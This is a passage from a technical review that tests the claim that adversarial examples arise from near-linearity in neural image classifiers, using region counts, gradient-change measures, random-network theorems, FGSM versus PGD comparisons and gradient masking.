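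ExactLine can also find narrow pockets of error that evenly spaced samples miss. Each logit is linear within a piece, so one can solve for the exact points where the leading class changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line, they found that sampling had missed a stretch of "strong left" inside a stretch of "weak left". The same calculation on the line from an image to its FGSM version would show, up to rounding error, whether that line contains any pockets.

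### More regions in the adversarial direction

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each image to an FGSM version that the network classified differently, and another to a randomly perturbed version at the same distance. They counted the linear pieces per unit of length on both lines. In one CIFAR-10 example, FGSM changed the pixels by 3% and the network's classification from bird to cat, and the line had 212.6 pieces per unit of length. The random line had 129.5, and the network still classified the image at its end as a bird. If the unit of length is Euclidean and pixels run from 0 to 1, the lines had about 350 and 215 pieces in total.

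They repeated the comparison on networks trained to be robust, using either adversarial training with PGD or DiffAI. DiffAI trains on computed bounds that cover every perturbation within a budget, instead of on individual attacked images. The table gives the median ratio of densities, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Ratio of region densities | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM line to random line, standard network | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
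| FGSM line to random line, DiffAI network | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| FGSM line to random line, PGD network | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |
| Standard to DiffAI network, FGSM line | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) |
| Standard to DiffAI network, random line | 2.50 (1.67–3.00) | 3.43 (2.78–4.42) |
| Standard to PGD network, FGSM line | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) |
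| Standard to PGD network, random line | 0.80 (0.62–1.00) | 1.51 (1.21–1.80) |

The authors concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM line clearly crossed more linear regions than a random line, regardless of how the network was trained. On MNIST, the difference was smaller, and for about a quarter of the images, the standard network's FGSM line crossed no more regions than the random one.

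However, a count of regions does not measure how much the slope changes at each boundary. A hidden unit switches when its input passes through zero, so the number of switches depends on how far these inputs move. FGSM changes the pixels in a coordinated way and probably moves many of these inputs further than random noise does. The linear explanation predicts this, along with a much larger change in the output. With normally distributed gradient entries, the FGSM line would move the margin 55 times as far as the random line. If it also crossed 1.78 times as many boundaries, it would cross about 1/31 as many per unit of change in the margin.

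The comparison between standard and robust networks also needs qualifying. The paper reports that robust networks have up to five times fewer regions and that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. The factor of five matches the upper quartile for DiffAI on CIFAR-10. The standard network had only about 1.5 times as many regions as the PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, and it had fewer on MNIST.

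DiffAI's training method may itself reduce the number of linear regions. Bounds on a ReLU unit's output tend to be loose if the unit can switch within the perturbation budget, so training on these bounds favors units that don't switch. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer regions, or something else causes both.

### How much the gradient changes

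Region counts cannot show whether claim (b) is true, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient in every piece along the FGSM line, weighting longer pieces more heavily. They reasoned that the linear explanation could still hold if the difference were near zero, because the pieces would then have roughly the same slope. The average difference over all the images was more than 250%, a result they summed up on a poster as "Linearity assumption is wrong."

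This figure measures the change in the whole gradient, but the change in output along a path depends only on the gradient's component in the direction of the path. Suppose an input moves along the first of two axes while the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5). The change, (0, 2.5), has length 2.5 and the starting gradient has length 1, so the gradient has changed by 250%. But the slope along the first axis is 1 at both ends, and if it stays at 1 in between, the tangent matches the output exactly along the path.

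A ReLU network needs at least two boundaries to produce this change. Its output is continuous, so the gradient can jump only at right angles to a boundary, and the slope along a path must change where the path crosses one. With two boundaries, the gradient can jump by (0.5, 1.25) and then by (−0.5, 1.25), which takes the slope along the path from 1 to 1.5 and back to 1. With hundreds of smaller jumps, the components along the path can cancel and keep the slope close to 1 throughout.

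In 3,072 dimensions, a gradient change in a random direction that is 2.5 times as long as the starting gradient has a typical component along the path of only 2.5/55, or about 0.045 times the starting gradient's length. The slope along the FGSM direction starts at about 0.80 times that length, so it changes by about 6%. If the same change pointed straight along the path, the slope would change by more than 300%. A gradient change of 250% is therefore compatible with a function that is almost linear along the path and with one that is strongly curved.

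ExactLine's output can already be used to decide between them. Within a piece, the slope of a logit is the change in the logit from one end to the other, divided by the length of the piece. Comparing those slopes with the slope at the clean image would test claim (c) without computing any further gradients, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The choice of output also matters. The paper says the starting gradient is the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. If the later gradients are also of the loss, the softmax alone could account for the result. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has perfectly linear logits and its margin falls from 2 to −1.2 along the path. Its loss gradient always points the same way but grows as the margin falls, and its average difference from the starting gradient is 250%.

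It is also unclear how the paper computes its "mean error", because it gives no formula. If the error is relative and computed pixel by pixel, pixels with a starting gradient near zero would inflate it. A mean over images can also hide a skewed distribution. For example, the mean would be 250% if the gradient changed by 2,500% for one image in ten and not at all for the rest.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a network can have far more regions than important changes in slope. It used integrated gradients, a method that attributes a network's prediction to individual pixels by averaging the gradient along a line, usually from a black image to the photograph. On three CIFAR-10 networks, these lines crossed an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 regions. With the best of three sampling rules, about 92, 92 and 223 gradients were enough to come within 5% of the exact attribution,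 excluding cases that needed more than 1,000. So few gradients may have been enough because the slopes changed gradually from region to region, or because they fluctuated and averaged out.

Claim (a) therefore fails, by hundreds of regions if the CIFAR-10 example is typical. This barely weakens the linear explanation, since Sotoudeh and Thakur conceded that the 2014 argument doesn't need (a). The 250% figure counts against (b), but how strongly depends on whether it describes the logits or the loss. As for (c), every line ended at an FGSM image that the network misclassified, so the starting gradient led to an error each time, however poorly it predicted the later gradients.

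### Alpha and alpha_part

In 2024, Melamed and colleagues measured how the gradient changes on much larger networks. They didn't look for switching points. For each test image x, they chose a perturbation v within the budget, divided it into 100 equal steps, and computed the gradient after each one. With vᵢ for the perturbation after i steps and N for the network, their two measures are

α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + vᵢ)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

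α_part = ‖∇N(x + vᵢ₊₁) − ∇N(x + vᵢ)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖.

Alpha is the size of the gradient's change since the start of the path, and alpha_part is the size of its change over a single step, both divided by the length of the starting gradient. Both are zero when the gradient is constant. In the example where the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), alpha is 2.5.

Alpha_part is hard to interpret alone because the same value can occur with very different values of alpha. Suppose alpha_part is 0.01 at each of 100 steps. Alpha reaches 1 if all the changes point the same way, is about 0.1 if they point in random directions, and never exceeds 0.01 if each change reverses the one before. Alpha_part also depends on the number of steps. For a smooth network, taking twice as many steps roughly halves it without making the network any more linear. A small alpha_part does rule out large jumps in the gradient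 between neighbouring points.

Melamed and colleagues tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255 and a transformer on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They averaged the results over all the test images. In random directions, both measures were very small and varied little between images. In the direction of the gradient, alpha_part was still very small, but alpha was larger and varied more, as small changes accumulated along the path. (The paper's text and the caption of its plot disagree about which panel shows which direction. The text's explanation fits only if the larger values belong to the gradient direction.)

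A small alpha means different things in the two directions. Along the gradient, the starting slope equals the gradient's full length, so if alpha never exceeds 0.2, the slope never changes by more than 20%. That would support claim (c) on this path as well as claim (b). Along a random direction on CIFAR-100, the starting slope is only about 1/55 of the gradient's length, so an alpha of 0.05 would allow the slope to change by nearly three times its starting value. Low values in random directions therefore show that the gradient is stable there, but the logits' slopes could still change a lot relative to their small starting values.

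The average alpha was nearly the same for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many entries (150,528 versus 3,072). Melamed and colleagues took this as a sign of near-linearity, arguing that alpha should fall with dimension, or at least not rise.

The argument is weak. With a fixed budget per pixel, the Euclidean lengths of the largest allowed perturbation and of the image both grow with the square root of the dimension. In the best-understood theoretical model, a two-layer network with random weights and a smooth activation, the change in the gradient depends on the ratio of those two lengths. That ratio doesn't shrink as the dimension grows, so dimension alone should make little difference, but halving the budget should roughly halve alpha. The two networks compared also differ in architecture, dataset and training procedure, so the comparison can't isolate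 the effect of any one of them.

Both networks were robust models from RobustBench, a public benchmark for adversarial robustness, so the averages, like the logit plots, can't replace the same measurement on standard networks. That measurement would take about 100 gradient evaluations per image and direction. The averages also don't contradict the 250% figure, which came from different networks and possibly a different output.

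### Theorems about random networks

For networks with random weights, near-linearity has a proof. Bubeck and colleagues studied two-layer networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x),

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. The entries of each weight vector wₗ are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, each output weight aₗ is +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the input x has length √d. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. For a smooth activation, the argument has three steps.

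1. With high probability, the output f(x) and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, whatever the dimension.
2. The second derivatives are at most of order 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. Moving the input a distance R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, which is small when R is much shorter than the input.
3. Since the output is of order 1 and the slope is too, a step of roughly constant length along the gradient changes the sign of f. That step is shorter than the input by a factor of about √d.

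The theorem for smooth activations requires the number of hidden units, k, to be subexponential in d. ReLU has no second derivative at its switching point, so the ReLU proof had to bound the change in the gradient directly. The ReLU theorem also requires k to be subexponential in d, and at least a constant times d·log²d.

The ReLU model also shows how claim (a) can fail while claim (b) nearly holds. With d = 3,072 and k = 200,000 hidden units, moving the input a distance of 3.5 in a typical direction, which corresponds to a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, switches about 2% of the units, so the path crosses about 4,000 boundaries. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length about 1/√k, and these changes mostly cancel because their signs are random. Their sum has length about 0.14, compared with about 0.71 for the gradient itself, so the gradient changes by only about 20%.

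Part of this stability comes from the linear term in the ReLU function, which equals t/2 + |t|/2. Even at two unrelated inputs, the gradients of the random ReLU network have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, because each depends on a random half of the units and the two halves overlap. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along the sum of all the aₗwₗ, which doesn't depend on x, would also change the sign, so in this model one direction works for different inputs.

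Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). They fixed the number of layers and drew all the weights independently from normal distributions. The narrowest layer, counting the input, must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Then, for any fixed nonzero input, one step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with high probability. The step's length relative to the input is at most a constant times 1/√d, and the constant grows exponentially with depth.

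In their proof, Bartlett and colleagues write the difference between the gradients at two nearby points as a sum with one term per layer. Each term combines the network's sensitivity before the layer, the units that switch in the layer, and the sensitivity from there to the output. The narrowest earlier layer is key to the proof because it limits the dimension of the set of signals that can reach a given layer. They also prove that very deep random networks, whose depth grows as a power of the input dimension, have nearly constant output and therefore no adversarial examples.

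*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* covers a broader range of activation functions. Its main theorem for two-layer networks shows that the relative size of the perturbation goes to zero as the network grows, but doesn't show how fast. The paper gives an explicit rate only for Lipschitz activations, which have bounded slope.

Many of these theorems guarantee little at realistic network sizes. For a smooth activation, Bubeck and colleagues bound the largest change in the gradient within a given distance. With d = 3,072, 10,000 hidden units, an activation whose slope and curvature are at most 1, a distance of 3.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is about 7.9. The gradient's length is at most about 1, so the bound allows changes of nearly 800% or more. The proof for deeper networks assumes a minimum width of at least (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ), where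 ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With C = 1, a single hidden layer and a largest width of 3,072, the required minimum width is about 10²¹⁷.

Experiments suggest that random networks behave this way at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs for each setting. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step changed the sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result, though the deeper ones needed larger d and k.

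These results don't carry over directly to trained networks, because the proofs assume a fixed input and weights drawn independently of it and of each other. The cancellation depends on that independence. If the 4,000 switches in the ReLU example all changed the gradient in the same direction, the gradient would change by more than 1,200% instead of 20%. Training adjusts the weights together to fit the data, and the theorems don't rule out gradient changes that reinforce each other in the trained network. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear as they train.

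Melamed and colleagues proved a partial result for trained two-layer networks. They assumed that all the training data lie in a linear subspace with many fewer dimensions than the input space, and that gradient descent trains only the first layer. The activation must be smooth, with a slope that never falls below a positive constant, which excludes ReLU. Under these conditions, when an input starts in the subspace and moves perpendicular to it, the gradient's component perpendicular to the subspace stays nearly constant.

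The result relies on the part of the first-layer weights that keeps its random initial values during training. Each gradient-descent update to a first-layer weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs, so it lies in the data's subspace and doesn't change the weight components orthogonal to it. The theorem applies the random-network argument to these orthogonal directions. It doesn't cover movement within the subspace, where the network has learned to tell the classes apart.

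## Comparing one-step with many-step attacks

Comparing FGSM with PGD is another way to test the linear explanation, specifically claim (c), that the first-order prediction is good enough to find the error. Most papers on adversarial robustness already report the results needed for this comparison. On an exactly linear loss, both attacks end at the same point, so any gap between the losses they reach proves that the loss is nonlinear. The loss can still be nonlinear if there is no gap.

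### A loss that fools FGSM

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts d₁ and d₂, each between −1 and 1, and the loss rises by d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂. The gradient at the clean image is (1, 0.2), so FGSM raises both pixels by 1. The linear approximation gives a rise of 1.2, but the loss rises by only 0.2 because the −d₁d₂ term subtracts 1.

PGD with steps of 0.5 starts in the same direction but corrects itself.

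| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.3) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 4 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

The largest gain possible within the box is 1.8. PGD reaches it because the second pixel's gradient changes sign once the first pixel has moved more than 0.2.

Along FGSM's straight path, both changes equal t and the gain is 1.2t − t². The gain peaks at 0.36 when t is 0.6, then falls to 0.2 at the full step, so FGSM would do more damage with a smaller budget. Along the straight line to PGD's endpoint, the gain is 0.8t + t², which is smaller than FGSM's before t reaches 0.2 and larger after that.

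Changing the sign of the product term gives a loss that is just as curved but has no gap.

| Rise in loss | Tangent predicts | FGSM gains | PGD gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ + 0.2d₂ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| d₁ + 0.2d₂ + d₁d₂ | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂ | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

In the second row, the curvature never changes the gradient's signs on the way to the corner, so FGSM still finds the worst perturbation. Only the predicted gain reveals the curvature, so all three numbers belong in the results.

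The gap also gives a lower bound on the linearization error γ. FGSM gains at least its predicted amount minus γ, and no perturbation can gain more than that predicted amount plus γ, so the gap can't exceed 2γ. In the third row the gap is 1.6, so γ must be at least 0.8, and its true value is 1.

### How to run the comparison

1. Draw a random sample of test images that the network classifies correctly. Use the same labels, loss, budget and pixel limits for both attacks.
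2. Compute the gradient g at each clean image and the predicted gain, which is ε times the sum of |g| if no pixel hits the end of its range.
3. Apply FGSM and record the gain in loss.
4. Run PGD from the clean image and from several random starting points, and keep the highest loss. Add steps until the loss stops rising.
5. Report the distribution of all three gains over the images, along with the error rates.

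The steps of an attack must add up to well over the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 7 steps of 2/255 in training and 20 in its hardest test, for a budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used a smaller margin, with 20 steps of 1/255 for a budget of 16/255, so a pixel whose gradient had the opposite sign in more than two steps could not end at the edge of the budget.

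Random starts matter even in the two-pixel example. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.5), its first step leads to (0, 1). There the loss no longer depends on the first pixel and the second is already at its limit, so PGD stops with a gain of 0.2, no better than FGSM.

Error rates are a poor substitute for the gain in loss because they saturate. If FGSM already fools the network on 91% of images, PGD can raise the error rate by at most 9 percentage points, however nonlinear the loss is. Error rates can also make a small difference between the attacks look large. If every margin were +0.1 under FGSM and −0.1 under PGD, accuracy would drop from 100% to zero even though the margins differ by only 0.2.

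The softmax makes the loss harder to interpret. If the logits are exactly linear, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the input, so it never falls below its tangent, and FGSM increases the loss by at least as much as the linear approximation predicts. A smaller increase therefore proves that the logits are nonlinear, but a larger one may come from the softmax alone. With more than two classes, the softmax can also cause a gap between FGSM and PGD even when every logit is linear. To remove this effect, a researcher can use the difference between one fixed pair of logits as the objective for both attacks, since FGSM is optimal for that objective if the logits are linear.

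### Results on standard networks

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM, a one-step attack, without comparing it with a many-step attack. On MNIST, it fooled a linear softmax classifier on 99.9% of test images, a maxout network on 89.4%, and a shallow radial basis function network on 55.4%. On CIFAR-10, it fooled a convolutional maxout network on 87.15%. The more linear MNIST models failed more often, as the paper's explanation of adversarial examples by linearity would suggest, though error rates also depend on the models' margins. When FGSM fails on an image, there may still be an adversarial example that the single step missed.

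Later papers provide the missing comparison between one-step and many-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues attacked two residual networks for CIFAR-10, one ten times wider than the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* tests Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with one-step and iterative attacks that push each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports results at smaller perturbation limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its CIFAR-10 figures come from FGSM at 4/255 and PGD with 12 steps of 1/255, and the comparison assumes that PGD was also limited to 4/255. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

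| Network | Source | Budget | Clean | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* | 0.2 | 99.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* | 4/255 | 93.1% | 55.2% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard, wide | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
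| ImageNet, standard | Kurakin and colleagues | 2/255 | 78% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, standard | Kurakin and colleagues | 4/255 | 78% | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | Kurakin and colleagues | 16/255 | 78% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained, wide | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

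Standard networks are clearly not linear across the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but a single gradient step still causes much of the accuracy loss. On the narrower standard network, FGSM lowers accuracy by 65 points and PGD by 92, so FGSM achieves 71% of PGD's reduction. At 4/255, half the usual budget, it achieves only 42%. Mądry and colleagues remark that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, but 4/255 is evidently not small enough for this on CIFAR-10.

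On ImageNet, the one-step and iterative attacks seem to perform most similarly at a perturbation size of 2/255. But the formula that set the number of iterations gives only two or three steps at that size, so the iterative attack had little chance to do better.

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples have much smaller gaps, of 8 and 10 points, which makes them look far more linear than the standard networks. But FGSM accounts for 78% and 75% of the total damage, not much above the 71% and 68% for the standard networks. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the PGD-trained networks are far more linear or only slightly more.

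#### When more budget makes FGSM weaker

Inception v3 classified 27.2% of images correctly under the one-step attack at 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. If the logits were linear along the attack path, an image misclassified at 8/255 would stay misclassified at 16/255. The rise of 2.3 points, or about 1,150 of the 50,000 test images, suggests that the step overshot, as FGSM does past 0.6 of the full step in the two-pixel example. Images that the network misclassified before any attack could account for some of the rise.

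FGSM hardly benefited from a larger perturbation budget. Kurakin and colleagues reported an ImageNet error rate under FGSM of about 63–69% for all budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. If the logits were linear, a budget sixteen times as large would change every margin sixteen times as much, and few images should still be classified correctly.

#### Random starts and repeated runs

Adding a random step before FGSM is another way to test local linearity. If the loss were linear, the random step would waste part of the perturbation budget and weaken the attack. This happened on the two PGD-trained networks, where accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.9% and from 56.1% to 60.3%. On the standard networks, the random step strengthened the attack, cutting accuracy from 27.5% to 19.6% and from 32.7% to 25.1%. For those networks, the gradient at the clean image was evidently less useful to the attack than the gradient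 a short distance away.

Starting with random noise also seems to make one-step attacks stronger on ImageNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives an error rate of 80.0% for an Inception v3 network under a one-step attack that first uses half of its 16/256 budget for random noise. Without the noise, the error rate was 70.5% in tests by Kurakin and colleagues, though the two papers used different samples of images.

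Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. If the loss were linear, every run would end at the same corner of the box. Instead, the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss was lower between them than at either end. The distance between endpoints overstates how much they differ in ways that affect the loss, since pixels that barely affect it can end up anywhere. But some of the adversarial perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, so a linear approximation there would predict that they lower the loss.

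The final losses, by contrast, were nearly equal from run to run, so extra restarts would probably not have widened the gap much. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

Their plots of the loss for five CIFAR-10 images also match the two-pixel example. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster near the clean image, but PGD always reached a higher loss at the largest perturbation allowed.

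#### The choice of loss on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested four Inception networks on 1,000 images with three attacks at a perturbation size of 16/255. FGSM produced error rates of 62–70%. The iterative attack on the same loss reached 73–79%, and the iterative attack towards the least likely class reached 99–100%. Part of the gap between FGSM and the least-likely-class attack comes from the change of loss rather than the extra steps. With the loss held fixed, iteration added 4 to 13 points for FGSM's loss and 29 points for the least-likely-class loss.

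The iterative attack's additional errors also did not carry over to another network. A second, independently trained copy of Inception v3 misclassified 52% of the FGSM examples made for the first and 51% of those made with the iterative attack on the same loss. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to one network's parameters. The results are consistent with networks sharing a linear component and everything beyond it being particular to each network, but they do not establish this.

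The CIFAR-10 results contradict this. PGD examples made for one standard network reduced an independently trained copy's accuracy to 6.6%, whereas FGSM reduced accuracy only to 27.5% even when it used the attacked network's own gradients. The two copies therefore shared whatever nonlinear structure PGD exploited.

### How many linearized steps reach the boundary

FGSM takes one step of the full allowed size, so it doesn't measure how far away the nearest error is. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It replaces each logit with its tangent at the current input, computes the shortest move that would make another class's logit equal the predicted class's under this approximation, and makes that move. It repeats this from each new point until the predicted class changes. For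 two classes with margin f, each move has Euclidean length |f| / ‖∇f‖. On a linear network, the first move would land exactly on the decision boundary. The algorithm lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary.

The number of moves DeepFool needs to cause an error measures how linear a network is over that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool needed fewer than three moves on their networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

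The small number of moves makes the networks look more linear than they are, because DeepFool works like Newton's method for finding roots, which converges very fast. Suppose the margin along the path is 3 − 4t + 0.8t², which reaches zero at t = 0.919. The first tangent predicts a crossing at 0.75, which is 18% too short. The second predicts 0.911, and DeepFool's extra 2% carries it over the boundary, so the attack still succeeds in two moves. The count therefore supports a rough form of claim (c) for the nearest error, but provides little evidence about a budget several times larger.

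DeepFool's perturbations were also much smaller than FGSM's. On four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM needed perturbations 1.9 to 3 times as large in the max norm. Much of that difference comes from how the two figures are defined rather than from curvature. DeepFool's figure averages the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, whereas FGSM's is the single perturbation size that fools it on 90% of images. If the network were perfectly linear and the images' distances from the decision boundary were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the ratio would already be 1.8. With exponentially distributed distances, it would be 2.3.

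A footnote is more informative. It reports that on some datasets, FGSM did not fool the network on every image, even with a very large budget. If the logits were linear and pixel values had no limits, a large enough step would always succeed. But such steps go far beyond the usual budgets, and the same failure would occur if the computer had rounded the gradient to zero.

### Power laws at small budgets

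At very small budgets, one-step and many-step attacks behave alike. Cubuk and colleagues found that the adversarial error, the drop in accuracy that an attack causes, grows in proportion to ε^B for small ε. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the exponent B was 1.2 for FGSM and 1.3 for 20-step PGD. For ImageNet networks under FGSM, B was between 0.9 and 1.1 at budgets below 0.2/255. Even at these budgets, the attack lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 25 points.

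If the network responds linearly, the exponent should be near 1. The gap between the top two logits then shrinks at a steady rate as ε grows, so an attack with budget ε fools the network on every image whose gap is below some multiple of ε. Cubuk and colleagues found that small gaps of every size, down to zero, are about equally common, so the number of fooled images grows in proportion to ε. The one-step attack towards the least likely class, which doesn't aim at the class with the second-largest logit, had an exponent of 1.8 to 2.5.

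FGSM's error rate grows as ε^1.2 and PGD's as ε^1.3, so the ratio of PGD's errors to FGSM's rises by only about 26% when the budget grows tenfold. This slow divergence is weak evidence about the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is forty times 0.2/255. The exponents also depend on how the logit gaps are distributed. A network that Cubuk and colleagues trained on randomly shuffled MNIST labels had the same exponent of 1.2 under FGSM on its training images. At larger budgets the error rates stop following the power law and level off, consistent with the flat FGSM error rates that Kurakin and colleagues saw.

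### Choosing target classes with the tangent

An indirect test asks whether the tangent at the clean image can predict which wrong class a many-step attack will reach most easily. Many attacks aim at one class at a time. AutoAttack, for instance, tries the nine classes with the highest logits after the predicted one. Melamed and colleagues proposed in 2024 to rank the classes by

(logit of the predicted class − logit of class j) / ‖difference between their gradients‖.

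On a linear network, this ratio is the Euclidean distance to the boundary with class j. Suppose one class's logit is 2 below the predicted class's and its gradient difference has length 1, while another's logit is 3 below and its gradient difference has length 3. The second class has the lower logit, but its boundary is only half as far away. DeepFool uses the same ratio but recomputes it at every step. MALT, the method of Melamed and colleagues, computes it once for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs a self-tuning version of PGD towards the nine with the smallest ratios.

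On nine robust networks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more.

| Dataset | Networks | Budget | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 0 to 0.07 points lower | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5 | 4/255 | 0.02 to 0.06 points lower | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

MALT is faster than AutoAttack because it leaves out three of AutoAttack's attacks, not directly because of its linear ranking. In the worst case, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the network and AutoAttack needs 9,727, of which only 1,800 are for targeted PGD. The ranking adds 100 passes to targeted PGD, but it chooses better targets. For one ImageNet network, Melamed and colleagues show that it leads to more successes than ranking by logits, with a larger share of them on the first target.

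That result supports a weak form of linearity, in that the gradient at the clean image still carries information about the far end of the path. But the ranking can be good even if the predicted distances are inaccurate. If every slope halved along the path, all the predicted distances would be wrong, but their order would be the same. The score also divides by the Euclidean norm, whereas the right divisor for a linear network with a max-norm budget would be the sum of the absolute gradient differences, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived. The attack that follows the ranking takes 100 steps, correcting for curvature as it goes. When Melamed and colleagues kept the ranking but replaced PGD with another attack, robust accuracy on one ImageNet network was 60.64% instead of 59.84%, a bigger difference than the choice of targets made on any of the nine networks.

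### Why a small gap proves little

A large gap between one-step and many-step results is strong evidence that a network is not locally linear. The gap is most extreme in some networks trained on FGSM examples, which withstand FGSM but fail completely under PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) attributes this failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts". A small gap does not establish that a network is locally linear, because it can have other causes.

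FGSM and PGD can give similar results simply because both succeed easily. On MNIST with a budget of 0.2, FGSM reduces the standard network's accuracy to 9.2% and PGD reduces it to 0%. This budget is so large that a single step is nearly always enough, and a network with strongly curved logits could give the same result. Lowering the budget until FGSM fails on about half of the images makes the comparison more informative.

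Both attacks may also fail, since they depend on the same gradients. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes has a margin of 2 on an image, and FGSM can lower that margin by 3. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by 100 leaves the classifier's predictions and adversarial examples unchanged. But the margin becomes 200, and the gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of about e^−200, which makes it zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM then returns the clean image, and PGD stays wherever it starts. The gap between the attacks is zero and the logits are linear, but neither attack finds an adversarial example, even though one is as close as before.

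## Detecting gradient masking in networks trained on one-step attacks

Gradient masking hides a classifier's adversarial examples from gradient attacks. Multiplying the classifier's weights by 100 does this without making the logits any less linear. Single-step adversarial training can do it by curving the loss until the gradient at the clean image points in a harmless direction. Only this second kind is relevant to claim (c), that the first-order prediction is good enough to find the error. Researchers have studied this kind since 2016, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about its cause.

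### Two ways to satisfy FGSM training

Single-step adversarial training lowers the loss on the FGSM image, which may not be the worst image within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a flexible network can therefore reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, or it can make the linear approximation of the loss so poor that FGSM misses the perturbations that raise the loss a lot.

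Suppose that before training, the two-pixel loss used earlier to compare FGSM with PGD rises by d₁ + 0.2d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes to the two pixels and each pixel can change by at most 1. Training can cut FGSM's gain from 1.2 to 0.2 either by shrinking the gradient to a sixth of its size or by adding the product term −d₁d₂ to the loss.

| Network | Rise in loss | FGSM gains | Largest possible gain |
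|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | d₁ + 0.2d₂ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Flatter | (d₁ + 0.2d₂)/6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bent | d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂ | 0.2 | 1.8 |

FGSM training scores the flatter network and the bent one equally, although the bent one is less robust than the network was before training.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM training cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Either real robustness or gradient masking could have produced that drop. The trained network's error rate was slightly higher, at 19.6%, on FGSM examples made for the original network. This hints at masking, because if the trained network's loss had been linear, its own gradient would have given the most damaging perturbation. But the gap is small, and an error rate of 19.6% suggests that the network had gained some real resistance to one-step perturbations. In 2017, Mądry and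 colleagues showed that many-step attacks break networks trained this way.

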